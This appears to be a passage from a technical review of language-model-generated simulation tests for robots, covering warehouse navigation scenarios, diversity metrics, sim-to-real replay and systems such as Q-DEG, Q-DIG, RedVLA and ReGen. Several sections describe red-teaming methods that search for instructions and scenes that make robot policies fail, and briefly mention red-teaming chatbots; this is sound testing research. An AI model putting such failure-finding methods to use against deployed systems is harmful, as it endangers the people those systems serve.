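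*Beyond Isolation* (2026) comes closer to the comparison a tester needs. It ran the same navigation model on a wheeled robot in a real scene and in a simulated reconstruction of that scene. It describes the robot's behaviour in the two as qualitatively consistent, which is a fairly loose standard. A robot can follow similar paths in both and still stop 30 cm from a worker in one and hit the worker in the other. But the method would be useful for replaying failures, because it removes differences between the real and simulated buildings.

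### A replay study

A study that replays scenarios on hardware could answer both questions in this section. It would need PAL's robot, a test hall with movable shelves, and padded dummies on motorised bases in place of people. The steps would be as follows:

1. RVSG, an evolutionary search and a random generator each get the same number of simulated runs in a model of the hall. Human reviewers remove impossible and implausible scenarios without knowing their source.
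2. The researchers pick 20 scenarios from each method in which the simulated robot often fails, and another 20 in which it rarely does.
3. They record how the simulated people moved in each scenario and repeat the simulation with dummies that follow the same paths and don't react.
4. They run the scenarios with real dummies and the real robot, using the same navigation software and settings. Each dummy starts when the robot reaches a certain point, so that a small delay doesn't prevent the encounter.

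Step 3 separates two possible causes of a mismatch. If a collision disappears when the simulated people stop reacting, it depended on the force model. If a collision happens with simulated dummies but not with real ones, the mismatch comes from the sensors, the wheels or the timing.

The study also needs the 20 scenarios that the simulated robot usually passes, because without them it could detect false alarms but not failures that the simulator misses. Volunteers could later replace the dummies in scenarios where the robot always kept a safe distance, to check whether people react to the robot as HuNavSim assumes.

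The researchers would have to decide how many times to repeat each scenario. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* examines the trade-off between repeating runs and using more varied test worlds, with an agricultural robot as the example. Ten runs would have a 97% chance of catching a failure that happens 30% of the time, but only a 65% chance of catching one that happens 10% of the time. Running 80 scenarios ten times each would take about 53 hours, at four minutes per run including the time to reset the hall.

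If 14 of RVSG's 20 simulated failures also occurred on the real robot, the estimated share would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 85%. PAL could use that estimate to decide whether the scenarios are worth an engineer's time, but it would be too imprecise to rank RVSG against a search method with 11 of 20 failures confirmed on the robot.

PAL's engineers would then repair the faults one at a time and rerun all the failed scenarios after each repair to see whether the methods had found the same failures. Suppose RVSG's scenarios exposed 12 faults and the search's exposed 10, with six in common. Together they would have exposed 16. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of faults, 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so about four would remain undiscovered. The true total would probably be higher, because both methods tend to find the easy faults first.

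## Does guiding the model towards failures make its scenarios less diverse?

Twenty scenarios in which the robot hits a worker who steps out from behind a shelf may reveal only one fault. An engineer who needs two hours to trace each collision would spend 40 hours on them and find only that fault. Wu and colleagues therefore want a small, varied set of scenarios that doesn't repeat similar behaviours with the same cause.

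Scenarios need to be relevant as well as diverse, meaning that they bear on the requirement being tested and the setting in which the robot works. A generator could produce a very diverse set by sending people to twenty different corners of the warehouse that the robot never visits, but the set would be useless for testing. For a collision requirement, someone has to come near the robot, which rules out most of the paths a person could take. Some loss of diversity is therefore unavoidable, and a tester needs to know how large it is.

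### Measuring diversity

Wu and colleagues measure how much the scenarios differ in their descriptions, the tasks assigned to people, and the simulated movements. Each score is an average over pairs of scenarios, and a set of ten has 45 pairs.

For the descriptions, a program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$, which is 1 if they point the same way. The diversity of $n$ descriptions is one minus the average similarity:

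$$\text{SDD} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

For example, three descriptions might have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Their pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96. The average is 0.79, so the diversity is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

For the tasks, the measure is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "carry box to desk" into "take box to desk" takes four edits but leaves the task the same, while changing it into "carry box to dock" takes only two and sends the worker somewhere else. New wording can therefore raise the score more than a new destination. The distance also tends to grow with the length of the texts.

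RVSG's published averages for this measure range from 4 to 12, which is very low for texts of a sentence or more. The program may have counted a change to a whole step or place name as one edit. Wording would then affect the score less, but longer lists of steps would still tend to score higher.

To compare movements, Wu and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two paths while allowing for differences in pace. It can pair one position on a path with several successive positions on the other, and it finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose a worker's positions along an aisle, recorded each second, are 0, 1, 2 and 3 m. Another worker starts one second later, with positions 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 m. Both zeros pair with the first worker's zero and every other position has an exact match, so the distance is 0. A third worker turns back after a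 metre, with positions 0, 1, 1 and 0 m. The best pairing with the first worker matches the positions in order, for a distance of 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 m.

Time warping ignores delays, which is a drawback here. In the worked example, the packer met the robot at the end of the shelf because both arrived after 16 seconds. A packer who walked the same path five seconds later would not meet the robot. Time warping would still treat the two walks as identical, unless the program warps the robot's path and the people's paths together.

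### More varied texts, less varied movement

The table averages the published scores over the five routes. The reduced version, without feedback or memory, has only one set of scores.

| Scenarios | Descriptions | Tasks | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced version | 0.136 | 4.4 | 62.5 |
| RVSG, collision avoidance | 0.222 | 5.6 | 42.2 |
| RVSG, stability | 0.194 | 8.5 | 60.0 |
| RVSG, efficiency | 0.192 | 10.0 | 65.7 |

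RVSG scored higher than the reduced version on both text measures in all 15 combinations of route and requirement. It scored higher on movement in only seven: four for efficiency, three for stability and none for collision avoidance. For collision avoidance, its average movement score was a third lower than the reduced version's, with a drop of 9% on Route 4 and 51% on Route 3.

The collision scenarios have the most varied descriptions in the table but the least varied movement, so a tester who judged diversity by the descriptions would have picked the wrong set.

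The drop looks worse next to the scores for repeated runs. When Wu and colleagues ran individual collision scenarios 30 times each, movement diversity averaged about 22 for both the harshest and the mildest scenarios, purely from variation between simulations. On Route 3, ten supposedly different collision scenarios scored 27.0, only slightly higher. If variation between runs accounts for about 22 points of every score, the part that comes from the scenarios fell by half, from about 40 to 20. This is a rough estimate, because such distances don't simply add together.

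Wu and colleagues head one of their lessons with the claim that feedback and memory "enhance test diversity". In the text below, they apply the claim only to language and tasks, and elsewhere they acknowledge that RVSG's ability to simulate diverse scenarios is limited. The heading is still misleading for a tester, because the robot responds to where people walk and never receives the scenario descriptions.

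### Why did movement become less varied?

Wu and colleagues suggest that the reduced version explores more broadly because it resembles random search, while RVSG's search is more guided. This is plausible because the model receives the best earlier configurations when it writes a new scene, and it may reuse waypoints that worked before.

However, RVSG used the same two loops for all three requirements, and movement diversity fell by only 4% under the stability requirement and rose by 5% under efficiency. So guidance alone doesn't necessarily make movement less diverse. But the gains in jerk and travel time were small enough that picking the best of five could explain them, so the guidance may have been too weak in those cases to reduce diversity.

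Another explanation, which is an inference and not one that Wu and colleagues offer, is that bringing people close to the robot makes their paths alike by construction. Suppose the robot drives the same way in two scenarios. At time $t$ the robot is at $\mathbf{r}_t$, the nearest person in the first scenario is at $\mathbf{a}_t$, and the nearest person in the second is at $\mathbf{b}_t$. Then

$$\lVert\mathbf{a}_t-\mathbf{b}_t\rVert \le \lVert\mathbf{a}_t-\mathbf{r}_t\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{b}_t\rVert$$

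On Route 1, the nearest person was 0.67 m from the robot on average in RVSG's collision scenarios. That person's position can therefore differ by no more than about 1.3 m on average between two typical scenarios. In the reduced version, the mean distance was 3.02 m, so the position can differ by up to 6 m. This limit doesn't apply to the person who is further away, which may be why the diversity score fell by only a third.

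The results across the five routes fit this explanation. People's movements varied least where RVSG brought them closest to the robot, and the correlation between mean distance and movement diversity is 0.94. But five routes is a very small sample, and people stayed furthest away on the two longest routes, where the length of the paths may also have raised the diversity score.

If the explanation is right, part of the drop in diversity is harmless. A worker walking 0.7 m ahead of the robot and one walking 0.7 m behind it follow nearly the same path across the floor, but only the first forces the robot to brake. Measuring people's positions relative to the robot would show this difference, and RVSG already records the positions needed for this.

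*Teach-to-Crash* measures the diversity of driving scenarios by comparing how two other cars are told to move around the car under test. At each of six steps, a scenario gives each of these cars a speed and a target region, chosen from eight around the car under test. Two scenarios are more similar the more of these regions and speeds they share, with speeds grouped into bands of 10 mph. In the first of its two set-ups, *Teach-to-Crash* found about 405 distinct failures per run, compared with 236 for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm, and 199 for ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into driving scenarios.

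ChatScene's count of distinct collisions is low because it caused few collisions overall, about 201 per run, and nearly all of them were distinct. By contrast, only 236 of the genetic algorithm's roughly 366 collisions were distinct. The paper attributes ChatScene's low count to varied wording that often compiles to similar behaviour, which would match RVSG's results but isn't supported by these figures. The definition of "distinct" is also generous, because raising one car's speed from 29 to 31 mph at a single step is enough to make a failure count as new.

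Wu and colleagues switched off feedback and memory together, so their experiment can't separate the effect of memory, which should make the scenarios more diverse, from that of feedback, which should make them less diverse. Running RVSG with memory alone would take only ten simulated runs per route and requirement. It would show whether the model can vary how people move when no score favours moving them towards the robot.

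### Why language models repeat themselves

The reduced version gives the model the same first prompt ten times, without showing it its earlier answers. Language models often give nearly the same answer each time they receive the same prompt. *SimpleStrat*, which proposes a remedy, gives the example of a model that chose rock in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this partly to the people who rate answers during training. Raters tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they gave higher marks for helpfulness to the answer that an untuned model considered more likely. Training on such ratings sharpens the model's preferences. Among equally useful answers $y$, the trained model's probabilities are

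$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias and $\beta$ is how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose the original model would write a scene with a worker crossing the aisle 50% of the time, two colleagues chatting 30% and someone dropping a box 20%. If $\gamma$ is 3, these become 78%, 17% and 5%. Ten scenes from the trained model would include about eight crossings.

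A loss of diversity isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's answers can also be too varied, depending on the model and the data. But *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that models asked for a random draw collapse to one answer, and that each stage of training after the first makes this worse.

Switching between models may not help much either. In a test of more than 70 models on real open-ended questions, different models gave strikingly similar answers (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). A tester who replaced GPT-4.1 with another company's model could still get the scenario of the worker crossing the aisle.

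### What makes the answers more varied?

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. A tester could ask for "five scenes with their probabilities", or for five scenes that each have a probability below 10%. In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. The tests included GPT-4.1, the model used in RVSG, and larger models gained more than small ones.

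It's unclear how much the probabilities add to simply asking for a list. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list and 3.01 when it added probabilities to the list. For stories, the list alone made almost no difference, but adding probabilities did. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers. Given up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them when simply asked for all answers and 87.2% with probabilities.

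Showing the model its earlier answers also increases diversity. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that answers were more diverse and of similar quality when the model was asked either for a list or for one answer at a time, with its previous answers included in each request. RVSG's memory is a version of the second method, which is consistent with its more varied descriptions.

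Scenarios need to differ in more than wording. *Intent Factored Generation* notes that methods for increasing diversity often only paraphrase the same response. Its method has the model first choose keywords or a summary, with more randomness than usual, and then write the answer. RVSG also chooses the scene before the details, but runs both steps at the model's default settings.

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the random choice away from the model. The model lists the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. For each decision, it writes several options and a random number generator picks one, with later options depending on earlier picks. With 256 answers per question from Claude Opus 4.8, this gave 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting. Plain lists came second, ahead of lists with probabilities, but needed 256 answers to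 reach the diversity that Gacha Decoding reached with about 55. The advantage grew with the number of answers, so it would probably be smaller for RVSG's sets of ten.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues tried their methods on robot test scenarios. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank, 2025) describes the closest trial, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro turned real driving scenes into unusual ones by changing one aspect at a time, such as the weather or the moving objects. The model wrote ten scenarios in a single answer in one version and in ten separate calls in the other.

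The single answer was slightly more varied for moving objects, with a similarity score of 0.84 for one prompt and 0.87 for ten. For temporary changes to the road, the score was 0.78 with both. The measure is likely to show small differences because the embedding model rated every pair of texts as at least 0.7 similar in all the experiments, and because the score compares each scenario only with the one least like it. Nine identical scenarios and one odd one would therefore look diverse. Hubert and colleagues didn't simulate the scenarios, so they didn't test whether a list leads to more varied movement.

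For a warehouse, the dice should be used to select details that change the encounter. The model could list four options each for where the worker meets the robot, the direction of approach, what hides the worker, where the second worker is and how the first one reacts, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Using the dice only to select whether the worker carries a parcel or a clipboard would vary the descriptions without changing the test.

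### Keeping the worst failure of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for failures while spreading the scenarios out, whereas random choices only spread them out. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm as maintaining an archive of solutions, varying some of them and using the results to update the archive. In a common version, the archive is a grid whose cells stand for different kinds of behaviour, and each cell keeps only the best solution found for it, which in safety testing means the worst failure.

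Here is an invented archive for the warehouse. Each cell is defined by where the worker came from and whether the robot could see the worker in advance, and the number in it is the smallest distance between the robot and the worker.

| Worker comes from | In view throughout | Hidden until the last two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The front | 0.9 m | 0.4 m |
| The side | 0.7 m | 0.1 m |
| Behind | 1.1 m | Empty |

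Suppose the next scenario has a hidden worker who comes from the side and gets within 0.2 m. The algorithm discards it because that cell already holds a scenario with a smaller distance. A scenario in which a visible worker comes from behind and gets within 0.8 m replaces the 1.1 m entry, even though three other entries have smaller distances. Any scenario that belongs in the empty cell would fill it, whatever its distance. A search for the smallest distance alone would keep the first scenario and discard the second, and might end with ten scenarios that all have a hidden worker coming from the side.

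The grid preserves only the kinds of variety that the tester thought to include. Wang and colleagues, who generate attacks on chatbots, sort them by type of harm and style of attack. They argue that distances between embeddings may miss meaningful differences in strategy, and RVSG's description score has the same weakness. Research on chatbot attacks faces a similar conflict between success and diversity. Simple prompting produces varied attacks that often fail, while reinforcement learning produces successful attacks that are nearly all alike.

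### Q-DEG

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) applies quality-diversity search to robot arms. Its system, Q-DEG, tests vision-language-action (VLA) policies by varying the scene, whereas a related system, Q-DIG, varies the robot's instruction. Q-DEG describes a scene with 25 numbers for the positions of objects, the camera, the light and the colours. The optimiser CMA-ES draws eight scenes at a time from a probability distribution, which it shifts towards the scenes that score well.

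Some proposed scenes contradict the robot's instruction. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the optimiser may put the bowl far from the plate. A program then moves the objects by the smallest amount that makes the scene match the instruction. Q-DEG subtracts the size of this repair from the scene's score, so the optimiser learns to propose fewer invalid scenes.

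The policy attempts the task four times in each scene, and the score is based on its failure rate. If all four attempts fail, the rate counts as zero, as if the robot had always succeeded. This stops the search from collecting impossible scenes. It also suits Q-DEG's second purpose, training the policy on its own successes in difficult scenes, because an impossible scene provides no successes to train on.

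Q-DEG's rule is too harsh for a manufacturer that only wants to find faults. A robot that fails 90% of the time in a solvable scene has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing all four attempts, so Q-DEG would usually give one of the most serious failures a zero. A warehouse tester could instead use a route search to reject unsolvable scenarios and keep the solvable ones that the robot always fails.

Q-DEG assigns each scene to a cell based on the policy's internal activity at the start of an attempt. It takes the activity of the last network layer before the policy outputs a movement and reduces it to two numbers, which place the scene on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Scenes in different cells therefore produce different initial activity in the policy. The two numbers capture about half of the variation in the original activity.

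Each cell also has a threshold $t$, which starts at zero. A scene with failure rate $f$ earns $f - t$, minus any penalty for repair, and the threshold then rises:

$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\max(f,t)$$

If the first scene in a cell has a failure rate of 75%, it receives a reward of 0.75 and raises the cell's threshold to 0.075. A second scene like it receives only 0.675, and the reward keeps shrinking with each similar scene. Eventually the optimiser gets a higher reward by moving to a part of the grid where it has found few failures.

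Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes around the default scene and with CMA-ES without the grid, using 3,200 attempts for each method and policy. They counted scenes in which the robot sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Q-DEG found about as many of these as CMA-ES for two of the three policies, and more for the most robust policy. Its scenes were also more diverse for all three policies, as measured by a separate image model. Unusual scenes apparently served as starting points for finding others.

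In this experiment, greater diversity didn't reduce the number of failures found. However, the diversity score compares pictures of the scenes, and a new table colour changes the picture but may not reveal a new fault.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, without regard for relevance. The policies failed most of these scenes every time. Of 800 scenes for each of the three policies, only 0, 29 and 179 led to both successes and failures.

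After the search, Zhao and colleagues trained each policy further on its successful attempts. The table shows the average success rate over four test sets: the original tasks and one set of difficult scenes from each of the three methods.

| Policy | Before | Trained on random scenes | Trained on CMA-ES scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
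| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG did best with every policy, but its lead over CMA-ES on π0.5 is small. The training also made the policies slightly worse at the original tasks. π0-FAST's success rate on them fell from 96.8% to 89.6%.

The last experiment used a real arm, a Kinova JACO, which had to find the right bowl in two tasks. Each version of the policy had 20 attempts per task. An attempt succeeded if the gripper got around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes; the arm didn't have to lift it. The policy trained on Q-DEG's simulated scenes did better than the original and than the policies trained on the other methods' scenes. Those policies often steered the gripper to the same wrong spot. This is good evidence that training on varied simulated failures helps a real robot. It doesn't show that the individual failures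 also happen on the real arm, because Zhao and colleagues didn't recreate the simulated scenes.

### Adding a vision-language model

CMA-ES works well with 25 numbers, but it can't decide that a packer has forgotten a label and goes back to the desk. A VLM could write such changes while a program manages the archive:

```
archive = {}
repeat 50 times:
    target = an empty cell, or the cell with the mildest failure
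    parent = archived scenario from the most similar cell, if any
    scenario = ask model to adapt parent, or write a scene,
               so that it fits target
    repair blocked waypoints; ask again if no route exists
    result = simulate(scenario)
    cell = classify(recorded positions in result)
    if cell is empty or result is worse than its entry:
        archive[cell] = (scenario, result)
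```

The program sorts each scenario by what happened in the run, not by its description. If the model describes a hidden worker coming from behind but the worker walks past in plain view, the scenario goes into the cell for a visible worker. This avoids the gap between RVSG's text scores and its movement score. The loop needs 50 simulated runs, as many as RVSG uses for ten scenarios, so each cell in a grid of eight would get about six runs.

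The score within a cell should be the smallest distance, not the average. Without a timing program like the one in SocRATES, the model would often miss the cells that depend on a worker appearing at the last moment.

Each scenario runs only once in this loop, so the tester should repeat the eight final ones. Ten repeats of each would take about half an hour of simulated driving.

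## Does the method work for robot arms, drones and cars?

The evidence is best for robot arms. Researchers have repeated a few model-written simulation tests on a real arm and got similar results, which nobody has done for RVSG's warehouse scenarios. For cars, language models have written scenarios that cause many collisions, but only in simulation. For drones, the most complete system writes valid test scripts, but its developers don't report any navigation failures found with them.

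### Instructions that confuse a robot arm

Unlike PAL's robot, a VLA policy needs a written instruction. It may open a drawer when told "Open the drawer" but fail when the same request is worded differently. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic search for wordings that make a policy fail, a month before SocRATES appeared. Red teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail.

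GPT-4o receives a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short task name, such as "turn_off_light". It writes several sets of instructions, and a program keeps the most varied set. The simulated robot tries each instruction, and another program checks the simulator's state to see whether it did the task. Instructions that led to failures go into the next prompt as examples.

A feasible instruction describes a task that the robot has learned and that is possible in the scene. Karnik and colleagues rely on the prompt to keep instructions feasible, and they don't check them separately afterward. The picture in the prompt should stop the model from mentioning absent objects, and the task name should keep it on the task.

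Success rates fell steeply with the generated instructions. On CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks, the policy 3D-Diffuser succeeded in 90% of attempts with the original instructions and 53% with the generated ones. On another set, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA, a larger policy, picked up a Coke can in 76% of attempts with the original instruction and 31% with the generated ones.

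Some of the drop may come from instructions that describe the wrong task. The instruction "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" had a success rate of 7%, one of the worst results. The paper's table lists it under the task of pushing something into the drawer, so a robot that obeyed it would count as failing. The text lists the same instruction under the task of opening the drawer, so the error may be only in the table. A person could have read all 270 instructions from one round on CALVIN in 45 minutes, at ten seconds each.

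Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, added a feasibility test to this idea. Their system, Q-DIG, keeps one instruction for each of eight styles, such as slang, rare words or needless detail. GPT-4o sees the scene and rewrites an earlier instruction in a chosen style. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the new instruction scores

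$$J = p(1-p)$$

An instruction scores zero if the robot always fails or always succeeds at it, and scores highest, at 0.25, when the robot succeeds half the time. The same research group later used a similar rule for scenes in Q-DEG, as Zhao and colleagues describe.

An occasional success proves that the robot can do the task, but not that the instruction describes it, because some policies hardly need the instruction. Srikanth and colleagues found that policies solved one group of tasks from the picture alone, so the team chose tasks that share a starting scene and differ only in the goal. In a separate experiment on a wider range of tasks, a policy that normally succeeded 94% of the time still succeeded 44% of the time when random characters replaced the instruction. If the success rate on a single task were 44%, the random characters would score 0.246, almost the maximum.

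Forty people also ranked instructions by how human they sounded. Q-DIG's instructions had the best average rank, 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasing by GPT-4o and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming. On a separate seven-point rating, Q-DIG's lead over plain rephrasing was not significant. Natural wording helps make a test relevant, but the study didn't measure whether each instruction was accurate.

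The table shows success rates for three policies on ten simulated tasks, before any retraining.

| Policy | Original instruction | Plain rephrasing | Embodied Red Teaming | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0% | 28.2% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

Q-DIG's instructions were harder than those of Embodied Red Teaming for only one of the three policies. Q-DIG had a clearer advantage in variety, covering 97% of the eight styles in these tasks, compared with 33% for the older method. That comparison favours Q-DIG, though, because only Q-DIG is designed to produce those eight styles.

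The most useful result for testers comes from an experiment in which a real Kinova arm had to push a Coke can. Srikanth and colleagues gave the arm the original instruction and four that Q-DIG had generated in simulation, and it attempted each one ten times.

| Instruction | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 |
| Q-DIG 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Q-DIG 2 | 7 | 8 |
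| Q-DIG 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Q-DIG 4 | 10 | 10 |

The two hardest instructions in simulation were also the two hardest on the arm. After further training on other Q-DIG instructions, the arm succeeded with the first of the two in seven of ten attempts instead of none. This is only one task, and four successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. An instruction is also much easier to carry over from simulation to the real world than a walking packer, since the words are the same in both.

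### Hazards in a picture and hazards on the table

A robot can complete its task and still do damage. Karnik and colleagues saw a simulated arm knock objects off a table after a harmless instruction to rotate a block by ten degrees. Two other projects test for hazards directly, one with edited pictures and one with physical objects.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model that might control a robot recognises a bad idea. Its picture questions come from a chain of models:

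1. A program draws a random frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a VLM, proposes a hazardous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
3. Imagen 3, an image model, makes the change.
4. Gemini writes several contexts for the new picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
5. People vote on which instructions are undesirable.

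The human vote covers only part of the data. The automatically generated picture set has 1,311 test instructions with 789 human labels, and its 288,421 training instructions have no human labels. Voting also can't fix questions that are too easy, such as whether a robot should swing a chainsaw around, which anyone can answer without seeing the picture. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and collected a smaller set by hand, partly to address it.

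Models given a generated list of safety rules agreed with the labels in at most 84.3% of cases on the whole benchmark, which also has text-only questions. No robot moves in this test, so a good score shows that a model can recognise a hazard, not that a robot would avoid it. An image model can also produce physically impossible scenes, such as a child standing where no child could stand, and no step of the method simulates what would happen next.

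*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the hazard into a physics simulator instead. It adds one object to an ordinary tabletop scene and leaves the instruction unchanged. People choose the hazard, the object and its starting position, and an optimiser then shifts the object according to how the arm moved. No VLM writes the scene. The simulator rejects positions where objects overlap or the scene collapses, and an annotator and a reviewer check that the task is still possible. The 135 scenes took roughly 7 to 11 hours of human work, at three to five minutes each.

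Six policies behaved unsafely in 65% to 95.5% of cases on average. The search probably raised these rates a lot, because it adjusts a scene up to ten times and stops as soon as the policy does something unsafe. When Zhang and colleagues replayed finished scenes on the same policy that had guided the search, it behaved unsafely in 46% to 71% of single runs. That is still far higher than the 0.5% rate for one policy without the added object.

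The human check of solvability looks lenient in places. In one group of three scenes, none of the six policies completed the task in 180 runs. Zhang and colleagues explain that the policies went for the added object instead of the right one. They may be right, but in their worked example, the annotator replaced the pot the robot was supposed to put on a stove with a different object. The annotator judged the task feasible because the robot could avoid the new object or turn off the stove, neither of which puts the pot on the stove. The scene is a fair test of hazard avoidance but doesn't properly test whether the robot can finish its task.

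On two real robot arms, the policies completed three ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time. With hazardous objects or obstacles added, they behaved unsafely in over 80% of trials. These trials used new scenes rather than copies of simulated ones, so they confirm that this type of failure also happens on real arms, but they don't show how well the simulator predicts a particular failure.

### Drone missions based on accident reports

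*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSimTest, a system that covers drone testing from the initial idea to the analysis of the flight. A developer types a goal, such as testing a search for a missing hiker. The system looks up similar cases in a collection of 205 real drone incidents, and a language model uses them to write a description of the surroundings, the mission and the properties to test.

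A person reviews this description and can ask for changes. Two further prompts then turn it into a mission script and a settings file for the simulator. A program checks both against fixed rules and returns any errors to the model. Phi-3, a small text-only model from Microsoft, does the writing. After the flight, a version that can also read images interprets plots of the sensor data.

All 25 mission scripts and 25 settings files passed the rules. This shows that the files were well formed, but the missions may still have been impossible. The rules allow speeds up to 30 mph and winds up to 50 mph. If the drone can fly no faster than 30 mph, a 50 mph headwind would blow it backwards at 20 mph, yet the validator would accept the mission.

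Two of the researchers rated all 25 descriptions relevant and useful. They report perfect agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 1, but this statistic is undefined when both raters give every item the same rating. In their comments, they noted that many scenarios had a "similar flavor". For example, one involved avoiding obstacles over a flood, and another involved avoiding them through smoke. The simulator couldn't reproduce some details, including the movements of a person drowning in a river.

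Duvvuru and colleagues flew generated missions in two simulators but don't report that any of them exposed a navigation fault. They tested the analysis separately on seven flight logs, each with a sensor failure they injected. The system identified all seven failures. However, they seem to have named the failed sensor in their questions to the system, and they included no logs from healthy flights, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

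### Driving scenarios that start from the outcome

In driving tests, language models write new scenarios, turn descriptions into simulator code, alter recorded scenes (as in Hubert and colleagues' trial), and judge realism (as GPT-5 did for Wu and colleagues). ChatScene does the first two. It prompts a language model with a few examples to describe dangerous situations, then converts the text into Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes.

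*ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order by starting with something the car does, such as changing lanes, and having GPT-4o suggest what could have caused it. The car may be making way for an ambulance, overtaking a slow truck or avoiding debris. The model then adds the objects and details that each cause needs, such as an ambulance behind the car with its siren on, and discards connections that make no sense. The scenario can include only objects available in the simulator.

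Next, the model turns the chain of causes into a state machine, a list of situations with conditions for moving from one to the next. A constraint solver, an ordinary program, looks for starting positions and speeds that meet all the conditions. The process produced a working driving scenario 80% of the time. Most failures came from conditions too strict to all hold at once. A tester loses little from these failures because the scenarios never run.

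ReGen's scenarios were more varied than ChatScene's on both measures of text diversity, scoring 0.23 against 0.12 on the first and 0.74 against 0.29 on the second. ChatScene generates only dangerous situations, so its narrower range is expected. A plain prompt to GPT-4o with more randomness scored 0.78 on the second measure, higher than ReGen. Neither measure accounts for how the cars move.

The collision rates in simulation are closer:

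| Situation | Highest of four older methods | ChatScene | ReGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a straight road | 51% | 89% | 90% |
| Obstacle while turning | 61% | 70% | 83% |
| Changing lanes | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Vehicle passing | 87% | 79% | 77% |

ReGen clearly outperforms ChatScene only in the turning scenario. Even there, the two methods overlap, because Nguyen and colleagues reused ChatScene's hostile road users and changed the context around them. They also converted their scenarios into Scenic by hand. ChatScene did well in this comparison but found fewer distinct failures than a genetic algorithm in *Teach-to-Crash*, so its ranking depends on the benchmark and on what counts as a failure.

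Collision rates were above 90%, so it matters whether a better driver could have avoided the crashes. Nguyen and colleagues inspected the scenarios and found nobody placed so close to the car that a collision was inevitable. But a car coming the wrong way at high speed may leave no time to react even if it starts far away. Running a second, more cautious driving program on the same scenarios would be a better check.

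ReGen also generates scenes for robot arms, but a richer story can add little to these tests. For example, a robot may open a door "to let the pet in", but the simulator can only place a dog outside the door, and the dog never walks in. The new purpose makes the text more varied, but the arm performs the same movement.

### What code checks and what people check

| System | What the model writes | Checks by code | Checks by people | Tests on hardware |
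|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied Red Teaming | Instructions | Did the robot do the task? | None reported before the run | None |
| Q-DIG | Instructions | Does the robot sometimes succeed? | How human the wording sounds, for a sample | Four simulated instructions repeated on an arm |
| ASIMOV | Picture edits and questions | None reported | Labels for part of the test set | None; no robot moves |
| RedVLA | Nothing | Is the scene physically stable? | Is the task still possible? | Similar hazards in new scenes |
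| AutoSimTest | Mission and simulator settings | Format and permitted values | Every scenario description | None |
| ReGen | Causes, objects and conditions | Can all the conditions hold at once? | Are collisions avoidable? | None |

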